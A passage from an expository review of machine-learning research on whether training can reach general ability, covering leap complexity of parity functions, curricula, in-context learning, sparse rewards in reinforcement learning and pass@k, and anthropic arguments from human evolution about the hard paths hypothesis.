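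$$\text{Leap} = \min_{\pi} \max_i \Big| S_{\pi(i)} \setminus \bigcup_{j<i} S_{\pi(j)} \Big|.$$

The conjectured number of training steps is the earlier plateau estimate with the leap in place of $k$, or about $d^{\max(\text{Leap}-1,\,1)}$. Each step costs about $d$ operations per neuron, so the total time is about $d^{\max(\text{Leap},\,2)}$. With 100 inputs, this gives:

| Function | Leap | Steps | Total time |
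|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3 + x_1x_2x_3x_4$ | 1 | 100 | 10,000 |
| $x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3x_4$ | 2 | 100 | 10,000 |
| $x_1x_2x_3x_4$ | 4 | 1,000,000 | 100,000,000 |

The formula leaves out constants and logarithms, so the ratios are more informative than the individual values. Adding the term $x_1x_2$ to the parity cuts the time by a factor of about 10,000.

The exponent comes from the strength of the signal at the start of training. For a product of $k$ inputs, the gradient's correlation with the target is of order $d^{-(k-1)/2}$ along the relevant inputs and $d^{-(k+1)/2}$ along the others. With $d = 100$ and $k = 4$, these correlations are about 0.001 and 0.00001. The number of steps scales as the inverse square of the signal, so a signal of 0.001 requires on the order of a million steps.

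The two-layer proof by Abbe and colleagues assumes bell-curve inputs, a restricted class of functions and a modified procedure that trains the layers separately. It covers step-by-step learning only for leaps that grow during training. For ±1 inputs and ordinary training, they have experiments. In one, a network with 100 inputs learned products of 1, 5, 9 and 14 inputs in that order. *Statistical-Computational Trade-offs for Recursive Adaptive Partitioning Estimators* (2024) still treats the general claim as a conjecture, though it mentions several supporting results for parities. The conjecture also assumes that the network sees each example only once. Abbe and colleagues expect that reusing examples would lower the number needed for a leap of 4 from about a million to about 10,000.

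If the conjecture is right, the widest gap determines the training time. Deleting the products of four, five and six inputs from the ten-term staircase with 100 inputs leaves seven of the ten terms. But the network would then have to get directly from $x_1x_2x_3$ to $x_1\cdots x_7$, and training would take about 10,000 times as long. So an environment with many intermediate patterns could still be very slow to learn from because of one gap.

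But there are many ways to close a gap. The definition depends only on which inputs have already appeared, so the missing products don't have to be restored. Adding $x_4$, $x_5$ and $x_6$ as separate terms would reduce the leap to 1 again.

### Easier tasks in the same data

In a staircase, the intermediate steps are part of each answer, but they can also be separate tasks. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) gave networks 64 random bits plus a few control bits that specified the task. There were four easy tasks, each to compute the parity of a different group of four bits, and a hard task, to compute the parity of all 16 of those bits. Of 40 networks trained on equal amounts of all five tasks, 27 learned the hard one within two billion examples, and most of these needed fewer than 200 million. None of the 40 networks trained on only the hard task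 learned it within two billion examples.

The likely explanation is that the first layer computes the four small parities and the second combines them. There are about 635,000 ways to choose four bits out of 64, and about 490 trillion ways to choose 16. Networks with only one hidden layer, which have no second layer to combine the parities, learned the hard task more slowly, and only 19 of 40 learned it at all.

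Under the hard paths hypothesis, most environments will produce narrow skill, but here an environment devoted to one narrow skill failed to produce even that. If narrow training fails for many valuable skills, developers who want only one of those skills will still have to train on broad data. Michaud and colleagues suggest that this may partly explain why general-purpose models are so strong at narrow tasks. But they call their task fairly contrived, and note that a self-driving car does not need to train on a broad corpus of text.

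*Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* (Wang, Nichani and colleagues, 2025) proves a sharper result for transformers. It studies an abstract version of questions such as when John plays, given that John is a quarterback and that the football game is on Sunday. To answer, the model must look up one link in the prompt (John is a quarterback), supply another from memory (quarterbacks play football) and then return to the prompt for the day of the game. The abstract version has $k$ links from the prompt and $k$ from memory. A transformer with $\log_2 k + 1$ layers can represent the solution, so five layers are enough for $k = 16$. But learning from full-length chains alone takes a number of examples or a running time exponential in $k$, for a broad class of algorithms that serves as a standard stand-in for gradient descent. If the data also include chains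 of length 1, 2, 4 and so on up to $k$, gradient descent succeeds in polynomial time.

It succeeds even if the short and long chains are mixed together from the start. This supports the easy paths side, since it means a collection of text doesn't have to be sorted by difficulty for its easier parts to help with the harder ones.

### When the order of examples matters

A curriculum is an ordering or mixture of training tasks from easier to harder. For parities, the easy examples are lists that are mostly +1. Let $\mu$ be the average value of each input. The covariance between the answer and a single input is then

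$$\mu^{k-1} - \mu^{k+1}$$

if the input is relevant, and zero if it isn't. With balanced inputs $\mu = 0$, so for $k \ge 2$ the signal disappears. If each input is +1 with probability 39/40, then $\mu = 0.95$, and for a parity of 20 inputs the covariance is about 0.037. The network can now pick out the relevant inputs one by one.

Cornacchia and Mossel (2023), in *A Mathematical Model for Curriculum Learning for Parities*, started training on such lopsided lists and then switched to balanced ones. This worked in experiments with 20 relevant inputs out of 100, where there are about $5 \times 10^{20}$ possible sets. They also proved, for even $k$, that the computation grows only polynomially. A network trained only on lopsided lists reached zero training loss but still made substantial errors on balanced ones, because it had seen almost no lists like them.

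Their method needs examples made to order. In *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*, Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024) instead sorted a fixed dataset. The task was to multiply together 30 inputs, each either 1 or −1. The network started with the lists that had the fewest −1s and moved on to the next group whenever its loss fell below 0.001. It learned the task with this curriculum, whereas ordinary training of the same network failed even with 100,000 examples.

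*Provable Advantage of Curriculum Learning on Parity Targets with Mixed Inputs* (Abbe, Cornacchia and Lotfi, 2023) separates the benefit of seeing easy examples first from the benefit of having them at all, by comparing ordered and shuffled training on the same mix of data. A network that sees the easy examples first can learn a parity in about $d$ steps, while one trained on shuffled data needs at least about $d^2$. For 100 inputs that is 100 steps against 10,000, again ignoring constants. But the theorem holds only if easy examples make up less than $d^{-4}$ of the data, which is one in a hundred million here, so a dataset with enough of them for the first stage would need well over ten billion examples. The lower bound also applies only to a noisy version of gradient descent, although the experiments showed a benefit from ordering under milder conditions.

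The order of training examples seems to matter most when easy ones are so scarce that they barely affect the average over the data. In Michaud and colleagues' experiments, easy tasks made up four fifths of the data, and no ordering was necessary.

### When easy patterns mislead

Some easy patterns lead away from the solution. Cornacchia and Mossel constructed functions that equal one parity when few inputs are +1 and a different parity otherwise. A network trained first on examples with few +1s learns a parity over the wrong inputs and has to start over. They proved that any curriculum with a fixed number of stages fails on some function of this type.

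Gaps in the data can have a similar effect. Suppose a network has to learn the majority vote of three voters, $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$, from data in which the first two never both vote −1. The correct function contains the product $x_1x_2x_3$. However, the function

$$\tfrac12\,(x_1 + x_2 + 2x_3 - x_1x_3 - x_2x_3)$$

gives the right answer on every case in the data and uses only products of two. If the first two voters do both vote −1 and the third votes +1, it gives +1, which is wrong. Abbe and colleagues found that transformers tend to learn the function with the shorter products in such cases, and proved that some simpler models do so too. The same preference for short products helps a network up a staircase. When the data don't rule out the simpler function, it produces a narrow solution.

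### In-context learning

In-context learning is a language model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. It is probably the closest thing to general ability in this literature, and it also depends on the data. Raventós and colleagues found in 2023 that it required a large enough variety of training tasks. In 2022, Chan and colleagues trained transformers to label an image after seeing other images with their labels. According to the summary in *Contrast Matters* (2026), the models learned from the context when related examples came in bursts, and otherwise stored the labels in their weights. Data in which a few items are very common and most are rare produced both kinds of learning.

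Natural language has these properties without anyone having designed it to, which makes this one of the better pieces of evidence for easy paths. More recent work has tried to measure how much repetition is necessary. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) looks at induction heads, the parts of a transformer that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what came after it. Whether they form depends on the probability that a pair of words starts to repeat within a context, and on the probability that the second word then follows the first. The paper speculates that both probabilities have to exceed a threshold somewhere between 0.1 and 0.2. Context length also matters. With contexts of only 32 tokens (words or pieces of words), induction heads were very weak at most, but *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*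 (2025) finds that longer contexts slow their emergence.

Repetition can also encourage a shortcut. *Contrast Matters* reports that a model may copy labels indiscriminately unless the examples within a context contrast with one another. It also cites a 2023 finding that in-context learning can fade with further training, much as the general strategy did in some of Raventós and colleagues' models. *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (2025) reports that giving more weight to rare, extreme tasks makes a model better at identifying the right task from its context, but worse at generalising if training data are limited.

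The models themselves also show signs of learning in intermediate steps. *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* finds that small transformers often have a partial solution during a plateau, and that their attention patterns improve before the loss drops. Two symptoms of these plateaus, repetitive output and nearly identical internal states, also appear early in the training of the language models Pythia and OLMo. This suggests that large models may also learn in a series of steps, but it doesn't show that they do.

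### From toy functions to general ability

A network that has learned a parity of ten inputs has acquired one narrow skill. These experiments therefore mostly test whether training can reach a solution, and provide much less evidence about whether the solution will transfer to different tasks. It is also hard to say how often, outside toy problems, unsuitable data prevent training from reaching a solution.

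One reason to think it is uncommon is that exact parities are fragile. Suppose the inputs are slightly unbalanced, so that $x_i = \mu_i + z_i$, where $\mu_i$ is the average and $z_i$ the variation around it. Then

$$x_1x_2 = \mu_1\mu_2 + \mu_2z_1 + \mu_1z_2 + z_1z_2,$$

and the single-input terms that were missing from the parity have appeared. Cornacchia, Mikulincer and Mossel (2025), in *Low-dimensional functions are efficiently learnable under randomly biased distributions*, proved that after a random shift of this kind most functions of a few inputs have a leap of 1. A two-layer network can learn any of them with about $d^2$ examples. Real data are rarely perfectly balanced, so they may contain a staircase that nobody put there.

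A slight imbalance in the data helps less when the target depends on many inputs at once. For a product of $k$ inputs, each with average $\mu$, the single-input terms shrink like $\mu^{k-1}$. When $\mu$ is 0.1, that is 0.001 for four inputs and one in a billion for ten. If general ability requires many things to be in place at once before any of them helps, a slight imbalance won't make it easy to learn.

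Abbe and Sandon doubt that images and sounds have this all-or-nothing character. They point out that the objects in a photograph correlate with whether it was taken outdoors, which correlates with whether the top left pixel is sky blue. A random network may already compute something related to the colour of that pixel, so training can build on it. Text seems similar. A model that has learned only which words are common predicts text better than one that has learned nothing, and learning grammar or facts improves its predictions further.

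But varied data does not guarantee useful intermediate steps. *Skill-it! A Data-Driven Skills Framework for Understanding and Training Language Models* (2023) tested whether a model can learn a skill with no more data in total when some of that data is for another skill. It treated the sources in the Pile of Law, a collection of legal texts, as separate skills and found that this was true for only 3.9% of the possible pairs. Document sources are a crude way to divide up skills, so this figure may understate how much learning from one part of a corpus helps with another.

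Nobody can calculate the leap of general intelligence, because nobody knows what its terms are. Natural text probably contains many intermediate patterns for skills that people teach in stages, such as arithmetic or programming. The hard paths hypothesis is more plausible for abilities whose steps people seldom write down, such as keeping a project on course for months, where the text may contain little besides the plan and the result.

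## Reinforcement learning when success is too rare to reward

In reinforcement learning, a model may get only one score for an entire attempt. If every attempt fails, all the scores are the same, so they provide no signal for improving the model.

GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a common method for training language models to reason, shows how this happens. For each question, the model writes a group of $G$ answers $y_1, \dots, y_G$. An automatic check gives each answer a reward $r_i$, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The method then compares each reward with the rest of the group:

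$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r + \epsilon}.$$

Here $\bar r$ and $\sigma_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The rewards push the parameters in the direction

$$\hat A_1 g_1 + \hat A_2 g_2 + \dots + \hat A_G g_G,$$

where $g_i$ is the gradient of the log-probability that the model writes answer $y_i$. Right answers become more likely and wrong ones less likely. But if all $G$ answers are wrong, every reward equals the mean, every $\hat A_i$ is zero, and so is the sum. As Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, the hardest questions are therefore the ones that contribute nothing. With the long parities, the gradient did at least vary very slightly with the right answer. Here it is exactly zero.

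Questions that the model always gets right are equally useless. If it answers a question correctly with probability $p$, the chance that a whole group gets the same reward is

$$p^G + (1-p)^G,$$

a formula that Mahrooghi, Lotfi and Abbe (2026) use in *Goldilocks RL*. With 16 answers per group, this is about 0.003% when $p$ is one half, 19% when $p$ is 0.1, and 98% when $p$ is 0.001.

### Twenty steps in a row

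Long tasks can push $p$ far below 0.001. Suppose a task has 20 steps, the model gets each one right half the time, and a single mistake fails the task. An attempt then succeeds with probability $(1/2)^{20}$, or about once in a million. If a checker could instead reward each step separately, and the model could retry a failed step from the same place, each step would take two tries on average, and the whole task about 40.

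A million attempts is a lot even for a training run. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) used 48 questions with 16 attempts each at every training step, or 768 attempts. At that rate, the first success on the 20-step task would take about 1,400 training steps on average, and one success would change the model only slightly.

However, the odds improve quickly as the model gets better at the individual steps. If it gets each one right 70% of the time, it completes the task about once in 1,250 attempts, and at 90% about once in eight. So the success rate can stay close to zero for a long time and then rise quickly. The reward for the full task is too rare to produce the early improvement, but training on a five-step version might, since a model that gets each step right half the time would complete it about once in 32 attempts.

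### A graph search that four methods failed to learn

*What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (Prakash and Buvanesh, 2025) tested this on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open language model, using a simple puzzle. The model receives a list of the connections in a star-shaped graph, which has several branches leading out from a centre. It must write the path from the centre to a given end point, and gets a reward only if the whole path is right. In the hard version, the centre has ten branches of length ten.

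Four training methods all finished with a success rate of zero. One was Dr. GRPO, a close variant of GRPO, which was bound to fail without any successes. The other three were refinements that should help when rewards are sparse:

- VinePPO scores each step of the model's reasoning. It starts fresh attempts from just before and just after the step, and measures how much the success rate changed. When none of those attempts succeed, the change is always zero.
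- Progress Rewards does much the same, but a second model makes the fresh attempts. Prakash and Buvanesh tried two second models that could already solve about 65% and 85% of the hard graphs. These gave non-zero scores to about half of the steps or more, yet the model being trained still learned nothing and often filled its answers with repeated characters. The researchers suspect that the second models were too different from the one in training.
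- Best-of-N-aware fine-tuning rewards the model for getting at least one of several answers right, which should encourage variety. On smaller graphs, where failures were still common, it pushed so hard against wrong answers that the model's output collapsed into repetition. A stronger penalty for drifting away from the original model prevented the collapse, but the model still didn't learn.

All four methods worked on tiny graphs with three branches of length three, which the model could solve about 20% of the time before any training, so a simple programming error is unlikely to explain the failures. Bad luck in choosing a branch can't fully explain them either, because a model that followed a random branch without mistakes would be right a tenth of the time.

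Prakash and Buvanesh then went back to plain Dr. GRPO and made half of the training graphs easier, with five branches of length five. The model learned the hard task. The second model with 65% accuracy had trained only on these smaller graphs. Much of the skill therefore carried over to larger graphs.

Two other mixtures failed. When the easy graphs had two branches of length five, the model often checked only two branches before answering, even when a graph had ten. When the easy graphs had five branches of length two, the model could look up the answer in the list, and it showed no sign of backtracking on the hard graphs. In both cases, the average training reward levelled off at about 0.5, which is what a model gets if it solves all of the easy half and none of the hard half.

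The GRPO formula explains why a model could stay there. Once the model gets every easy graph right and every hard graph wrong, all the answers in each group have the same reward, so neither half of the data produces a gradient. A proper search would double the model's score, but no small change towards it increases the reward.

This is probably the closest small-scale analogue of Ngo's claim that an environment needs particular features to keep a model from settling into narrow skills. The model and algorithm stayed the same, and only the graphs changed. The useful graphs had enough branches to require search and were long enough to require careful tracing. Each of the other two kinds lacked one of these features, so the model could solve it with a shortcut.

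But when Prakash and Buvanesh mixed all four kinds of graph in equal parts, the model learned every kind. They didn't have to know in advance which easy graphs would help, or put them in order. This favours easy paths, as long as a developer's pool of tasks contains the easy tasks that help. The experiment used only one small model on one artificial task, though, and the researchers leave open how far the result extends to mathematics or programming.

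### Does reinforcement learning add abilities or sharpen them?

Perhaps reinforcement learning can't teach a language model anything new, and only makes it do reliably what it could already do occasionally. Text prediction would then set the limit on the model's abilities, and no collection of RL environments could raise that limit much.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, made the best-known case for this view. They used a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. To estimate it for one problem, researchers can make $N$ attempts, count the $c$ correct ones, and compute the chance that a random selection of $k$ includes at least one of them:

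$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{N-c}{k} \bigg/ \binom{N}{k}.$$

Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while pass@k for a large $k$ indicates what the model can produce at all. The two can rank models differently. Suppose one model always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest, while a second solves every problem 5% of the time. The first scores higher on pass@1, by 50% to 5%, but the second scores higher on pass@100, by 99% to 50%.

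Yue and colleagues found this kind of reversal in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. Models did better after reinforcement learning when they had one attempt at each problem, but the original "base" models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds. With 128 attempts on a mathematics benchmark called Minerva, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version. In another experiment, training raised the share of problems solved in one attempt from 26.1% to 42.5% but lowered the share solved at least once in 256 attempts. On a 2024 mathematics competition, a base model could solve nearly all the problems that its trained version could.

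Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. Yue and colleagues read the base model's reasoning on 25 very hard questions it had answered correctly, all from one benchmark, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them. They also found that distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's worked solutions, did raise pass@k at large $k$. So the smaller models could learn new ways of reasoning, but reinforcement learning hadn't produced them.

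Still, whether an ability counts as new depends on the choice of $k$. On the 20-step task above, the base model would have about a 0.02% chance of succeeding even once in 256 attempts. If training made it reliable, pass@256 would show a new ability, although the base model could already do each step half the time. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random typing would eventually produce a correct answer if $k$ were astronomically large. Whether a one-in-a-million success rate counts as an existing ability hardly matters to a developer, because a training run might never produce a success.

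Yue and colleagues left open whether much more reinforcement learning would change the result, and some later work suggests it can. Sun and colleagues cite ProRL, a project that trained for longer and improved on puzzles the base model did poorly on. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learn Hard Problems During RL with Reference Guided Fine-tuning*, found that reinforcement learning raised pass@k over a wide range of $k$. They attribute the difference from Yue and colleagues' result to a different base model and more attempts per question during training. Together, these findings make it doubtful that the base model sets a fixed limit, though neither refutes the earlier measurements.

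### A long plateau and then success

Sun and colleagues provide the clearest case of a model mastering problems it could not solve at first. They adapted Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game about sorting robots by the coloured tape they carry, into a programming language that no model could have seen before. In one family of puzzles, the program had to accept any tape that contained a given sequence of colours. Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a model with four billion parameters, solved none of these puzzles, even with 128 attempts at each.

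As expected, the model made no progress when it was rewarded only for complete solutions. The researchers then gave partial credit for each test case that a program passed. The model improved for about 100 steps and then stalled, with hardly any complete solutions. Presumably a program can pass many of the tests without the idea that would solve the puzzle. But the model now succeeded just often enough to learn from complete solutions alone. When the researchers went back to rewarding only those, the success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps and then jumped to nearly 100%.

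Anyone who had stopped the run after 400 steps would have concluded that the model couldn't learn the task. The long plateaus in supervised training pose the same problem, which is a reason to be careful with negative results such as those of Yue and colleagues.

Easier puzzles could replace the partial credit, but only if they were the right ones. Sun and colleagues trained the model on some basic puzzles, then on one of two intermediate families of similar difficulty. The first family required recognising patterns in the tape, and training on it led to near-complete mastery of the target puzzles. The second required reading the tape as a number and comparing it with a threshold, and it left the model with a low success rate on the target puzzles. The target puzzles also require pattern recognition, so this resembles the result with the star graphs. Partial credit didn't always work either.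 On a harder family, the model given partial credit passed a few more test cases but never solved a puzzle completely.

### Combining skills and inventing new ones

If models could combine the skills they practise, developers would need far fewer environments, because a modest number of skills has an enormous number of combinations. The evidence on whether they can is mixed.

Sun and colleagues trained a model to write programs that simulate bouncing balls. It practised several skills separately, such as handling gravity or a moving box. After training, it solved 60–70% of problems that combined two of these skills, up from almost none. In mathematics, however, *OMEGA* (2025), an earlier study by several of the same researchers, found that models became good at separate skills but in almost all cases failed at problems that needed two together. Sun and colleagues suggest that skills are easier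 to combine in simulation code because the model can simply merge the parts, while a mathematical problem may need a new line of reasoning to connect the skills.

Training on combined problems seems to help. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of problems so that the second needed the answer to the first. A four-billion-parameter model trained on these pairs reached 69% accuracy on chains of three problems, compared with 40% when trained on the original problems. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that training on combined tasks also improves the individual skills, but training only on the individual skills may not be enough for the combined tasks.

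It is less clear whether a model can learn to combine skills without having seen examples of them combined. *Select and Improve* (2026) fine-tuned a model on chains of two short algebra problems, and reinforcement learning then extended the skill to chains of three to five. Without the two-problem examples, reinforcement learning brought no improvement, even though the model could solve each problem separately. The paper notes that this result is in tension with work by Lifan Yuan and colleagues, who found that reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills it already has.

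*How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) trained models to combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. After training, the models could handle more numbers than they had practised with, as well as expressions with new structures. Here too, the easier cases came first, with the models mastering shallow, balanced expressions before deep, lopsided ones.

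None of these results shows a model inventing a new method. Sun and colleagues also tested the simulation model on qualitatively different problems, in which special starting conditions make the ball's motion repeat perfectly, and it scored close to zero. *OMEGA* reports much the same for mathematical problems that need a new strategy. Even with familiar skills, success dropped from 70–85% at the difficulty used in training to single digits on the hardest problems. Overcoming the zero-reward problem therefore helps a model reach a solution, but doesn't by itself produce the general ability that the hard paths hypothesis is about.

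### Curricula for language models in 2026

Several methods from 2026 try to produce the missing successes deliberately, or to avoid wasting attempts on questions that give no signal. They use the same idea as the supervised curricula for parities, but adapt to what a particular model can do.

Cai and colleagues repeat a cycle of three stages. They first give the model 256 attempts at each training problem to find out which ones it can barely solve and which it can't solve at all. A teacher model then writes worked solutions to just 20 problems, ten of each kind, and the model trains on those solutions. Finally, the model does ordinary reinforcement learning on problems of suitable difficulty.

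After three cycles, pass@256 was on average 9.8 percentage points higher than for the five base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. Across the five models, there were 538 cases where a base model couldn't solve a test problem in 256 attempts, and 226 of these became solvable. The total fell only to 350, so about 38 cases that had been solvable must have become unsolved. The result doesn't contradict Yue and colleagues as directly as the title suggests, because they had already found that a teacher's solutions can extend what a model can do.

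Wu and colleagues used solutions written by people. Training the model directly on these worked poorly, perhaps because their style is too far from the model's own reasoning. Instead, they showed the model the first 80% of a solution as a hint and asked it to solve the problem itself. They then trained it on the correct answers it had found with and without hints before starting reinforcement learning.

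With 64 attempts at each of 4,428 olympiad-level problems, the model solved 5.85% of the problems only with hints and 3.61% only without them, so some of the difference is probably luck. Training with hints also produced modest final gains, with accuracy on three competition benchmarks of 70.0%, 61.6% and 40.3%, compared with 67.1%, 60.5% and 39.8% for reinforcement learning alone. Without hints, raising the number of attempts per question from 16 to 64 improved the same three scores by about 4 to 6 points each.

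Mahrooghi and colleagues use a method that needs neither a teacher nor solutions. A small second model predicts how much the rewards will vary within a group of answers to each question, and picks the questions where they should vary most. For right-or-wrong rewards, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the success rate of the model being trained, so it is largest when that model succeeds half the time. On a collection of over three million mathematics problems, five models with one to seven billion parameters needed 28–64% fewer training steps to match ordinary GRPO, and they ended with higher accuracy. The method uses questions that already give some signal more efficiently, but it can reach harder questions only if practice on the easier ones makes them solvable.

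*Learning to Reason with Curriculum I*, by Rajaraman, Huang and colleagues (2026), analyses mathematically what such selection can achieve. In an autocurriculum, the model's own results determine which problems it trains on next. For reinforcement learning, the number of attempts needed falls from roughly

$$\frac{d\,C}{\varepsilon} \quad \text{to} \quad d\,C + \frac{d}{\varepsilon}.$$

Here $d$ measures the complexity of the class of models, and $\varepsilon$ is the error rate that the developer will accept. $C$ measures how badly the starting model covers the correct reasoning, and is roughly one divided by the probability that it produces a correct solution. If $C$ is a million and $\varepsilon$ is 1%, the total falls about a hundredfold, from $100{,}000{,}000\,d$ to about $1{,}000{,}100\,d$. Nearly all of what remains comes from $C$, which choosing problems well doesn't reduce.

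The saving is larger with a teacher. If the teacher provides worked solutions only for problems the model currently gets wrong, the number of solutions needed barely depends on the target accuracy. Without this selection, reaching an error rate of 0.1% takes about ten times as many solutions as reaching 1%.

### What a curriculum needs to start with

All of these methods rely on an automatic way to check answers. They differ in where the first successes come from.

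| Method | Source of the first successes | Teacher or reference solutions? |
|---|---|---|
| Prakash and Buvanesh | Smaller graphs that the model can sometimes solve | No |
| Sun and colleagues | Partial credit, or related easier puzzles | No |
| Mahrooghi and colleagues | Questions that the model already sometimes gets right | No |
| Rajaraman and colleagues, reinforcement learning | The starting model's own successes, however rare | No |
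| Rajaraman and colleagues, fine-tuning | Worked solutions to problems the model gets wrong | Yes, a teacher |
| Cai and colleagues | Worked solutions to 20 problems per cycle | Yes, a teacher |
| Wu and colleagues | Hints from solutions written by people | Yes, reference solutions |

When these ingredients are available, a curriculum can make a task learnable even if the model never succeeded at it before. This happened with two of the tasks, without any change to the model's design or size. So the failure of reinforcement learning on a task is weak evidence that it would fail for a developer who is free to add other tasks. This counts against a strong version of the hard paths hypothesis, at least for skills with a clear test and easier variants.

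A teacher is a more limited remedy, because the strongest model in the world has no stronger model to learn from. Its developers would need people who can demonstrate the ability, or easier tasks that lead up to it. Pretraining on text helps by giving the model some initial ability at a huge variety of easy tasks. This is presumably why the small Qwen model could solve a fifth of the tiny graphs before any reinforcement learning. That fits Ngo's suggestion that rare rewards hinder an agent less if it already has some intelligence.

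The right intermediate tasks may be the hardest ingredient to supply for general ability. A smaller star graph is easy to generate and obviously similar to the larger one, but it is much less clear what the smaller version of a year-long research project is. A model trained on shorter projects, the natural choice, might complete an afternoon's work without ever having to revise its plan or notice that an early assumption was wrong. It could then score perfectly on the short projects and still fail every long one, like the model that learned to check only two branches.

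## What human evolution can and cannot show

Our ancestors became generally intelligent even though nobody chose their training tasks or arranged them from easy to hard. Ngo suspects that many people dismiss the hard paths hypothesis for this reason. They think that if blind natural selection found a path to general intelligence, the path can't be very hard, and researchers who design environments should find one sooner.

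The roboticist Hans Moravec and the philosopher David Chalmers have both argued from evolution to the feasibility of AI. Moravec compared AI to flight, which birds, bats and insects showed to be possible long before people managed it. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, break the argument into four premises:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If it did, then producing human intelligence is not very hard for evolution.
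3. If it is not very hard for evolution, it is not extremely difficult for engineers.
4. If it is not extremely difficult for engineers, they will probably do it before long.

They accept the first premise and are willing to grant the fourth. The third premise needs a separate reason for optimism about engineers, which the evolutionary record can't provide.

Ngo disputes the second premise by appealing to an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because people can observe only the cases that produced observers. Suppose that general intelligence evolves on one planet in a trillion trillion. Everywhere else, life develops only narrow skills and nobody is there to notice. The inhabitants of the one planet would find that their environment was good enough, but they would also find this if general intelligence evolved on every planet. So our existence proves that suitable environments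 are possible, but we can't infer from it how rare they are.

This works only if the universe is large enough for intelligence to arise somewhere even when it is very rare. If there were only one planet, our existence would look like real evidence that intelligence isn't too hard to evolve.

### Two ways to reason from our own existence

Philosophers disagree about whether Ngo's reply is right because they disagree about what people may infer from their own existence. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the two main positions with a coin toss. God creates ten people in numbered rooms if the coin lands heads, and a thousand if it lands tails. You know this and find yourself in one of the first ten rooms, and you must then judge how the coin landed.

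According to the self-sampling assumption (SSA), you should reason as if you were a random sample from all the observers in your reference class, which here means everyone God created. After heads, everyone is in the first ten rooms, but after tails only 1% of people are. You should therefore be about 99% confident in heads.

Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), your existence is also a reason to favour hypotheses with more observers. This makes tails 100 times as likely as heads before you see your room number. Seeing the number then shifts the odds towards heads by a factor of 100, so you end up with even odds.

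To apply this to evolution, Shulman and Bostrom compare two extreme hypotheses. On the easy one, a smooth series of improvements leads from the simplest nervous systems to human-level brains, and most planets with life get there. On the hard one, there is no smooth path, and only one such planet in $10^{1000}$ does. Let $E$ be the observation that intelligence evolved on our own planet. By Bayes' rule,

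$$\frac{P(\text{easy}\mid E)}{P(\text{hard}\mid E)} = \frac{P(\text{easy})}{P(\text{hard})} \times \frac{P(E\mid \text{easy})}{P(E\mid \text{hard})}.$$

Under SSA, with evolved civilisations as the reference class, every member observes $E$ on either hypothesis, so the last factor is 1 and the odds don't change, as Ngo says. Under SIA, the odds shift towards the easy hypothesis by a factor of about $10^{1000}$, which would outweigh any evidence against it.

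Few people will be comfortable with what SIA implies. Shulman and Bostrom point out that someone who accepts it should bet ten billion dollars against a cent that intelligence isn't this hard to evolve, even if all the other evidence favoured the hard hypothesis by a trillion trillion to one. Such a person should also be certain that the universe contains infinitely many observers like us, if they gave the idea any finite chance to begin with. SIA doesn't favour the easiest possible evolution, though, because if intelligence usually arose early, fewer observers would find themselves on a planet as old as ours.

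Even SIA is compatible with the hard paths hypothesis, because Shulman and Bostrom's hypotheses are about planets and Ngo's is about environments. A planet contains a huge number of environments, and only one of them has to produce general intelligence. In *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021) recount an old debate on this point. The biologist Ernst Mayr argued that human-level intelligence must be improbable, since only one of about 50 billion species on Earth evolved it. The astronomer Carl Sagan answered that many individually unlikely paths can add up to a high probability.

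Evolution on a planet could reliably produce general intelligence even if very few environments lead to it. Suppose that one species in a billion, independently of the others, lives in circumstances that do. A planet with 50 billion species would then almost certainly produce general intelligence, while a developer who tried a thousand environments at random would have about a one in a million chance. The example is simplified, since real developers don't choose at random and related species don't provide independent trials.

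### What our ancestors may have needed

Ngo thinks the human ancestral environment had many special features. He admits that if a careful examination found none, the human case would be strong evidence for easy paths. His list, which he calls incomplete, includes large groups, the calories in cooked meat, coordinated hunting, sexual selection and the possibility of infidelity, long childhoods with close parental relationships, the benefits of teaching, and the benefits of noticing when others break norms. It also includes dexterous fingers, vocal ability and sharp senses. If human intelligence required all of these to come together in the right way, an environment with the same effect will be hard to design, especially since researchers probably haven't found all the relevant factors.

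The list is weaker evidence than it looks. Every species has many peculiarities, so a successful one would have a long list of them whether or not they mattered. Nobody knows which items on this list were necessary, which only helped, and which could have replaced one another.

Ngo's thought experiment is meant to get around this. Some animal species is given as many neurons as humans have, but its brain magically stays at its present size and weight and uses no energy. The animals' bodies stay fixed, and only their brains evolve, without human interference, for about a hundred million years. The question is how many species would become intelligent enough to do advanced mathematics or discover scientific laws.

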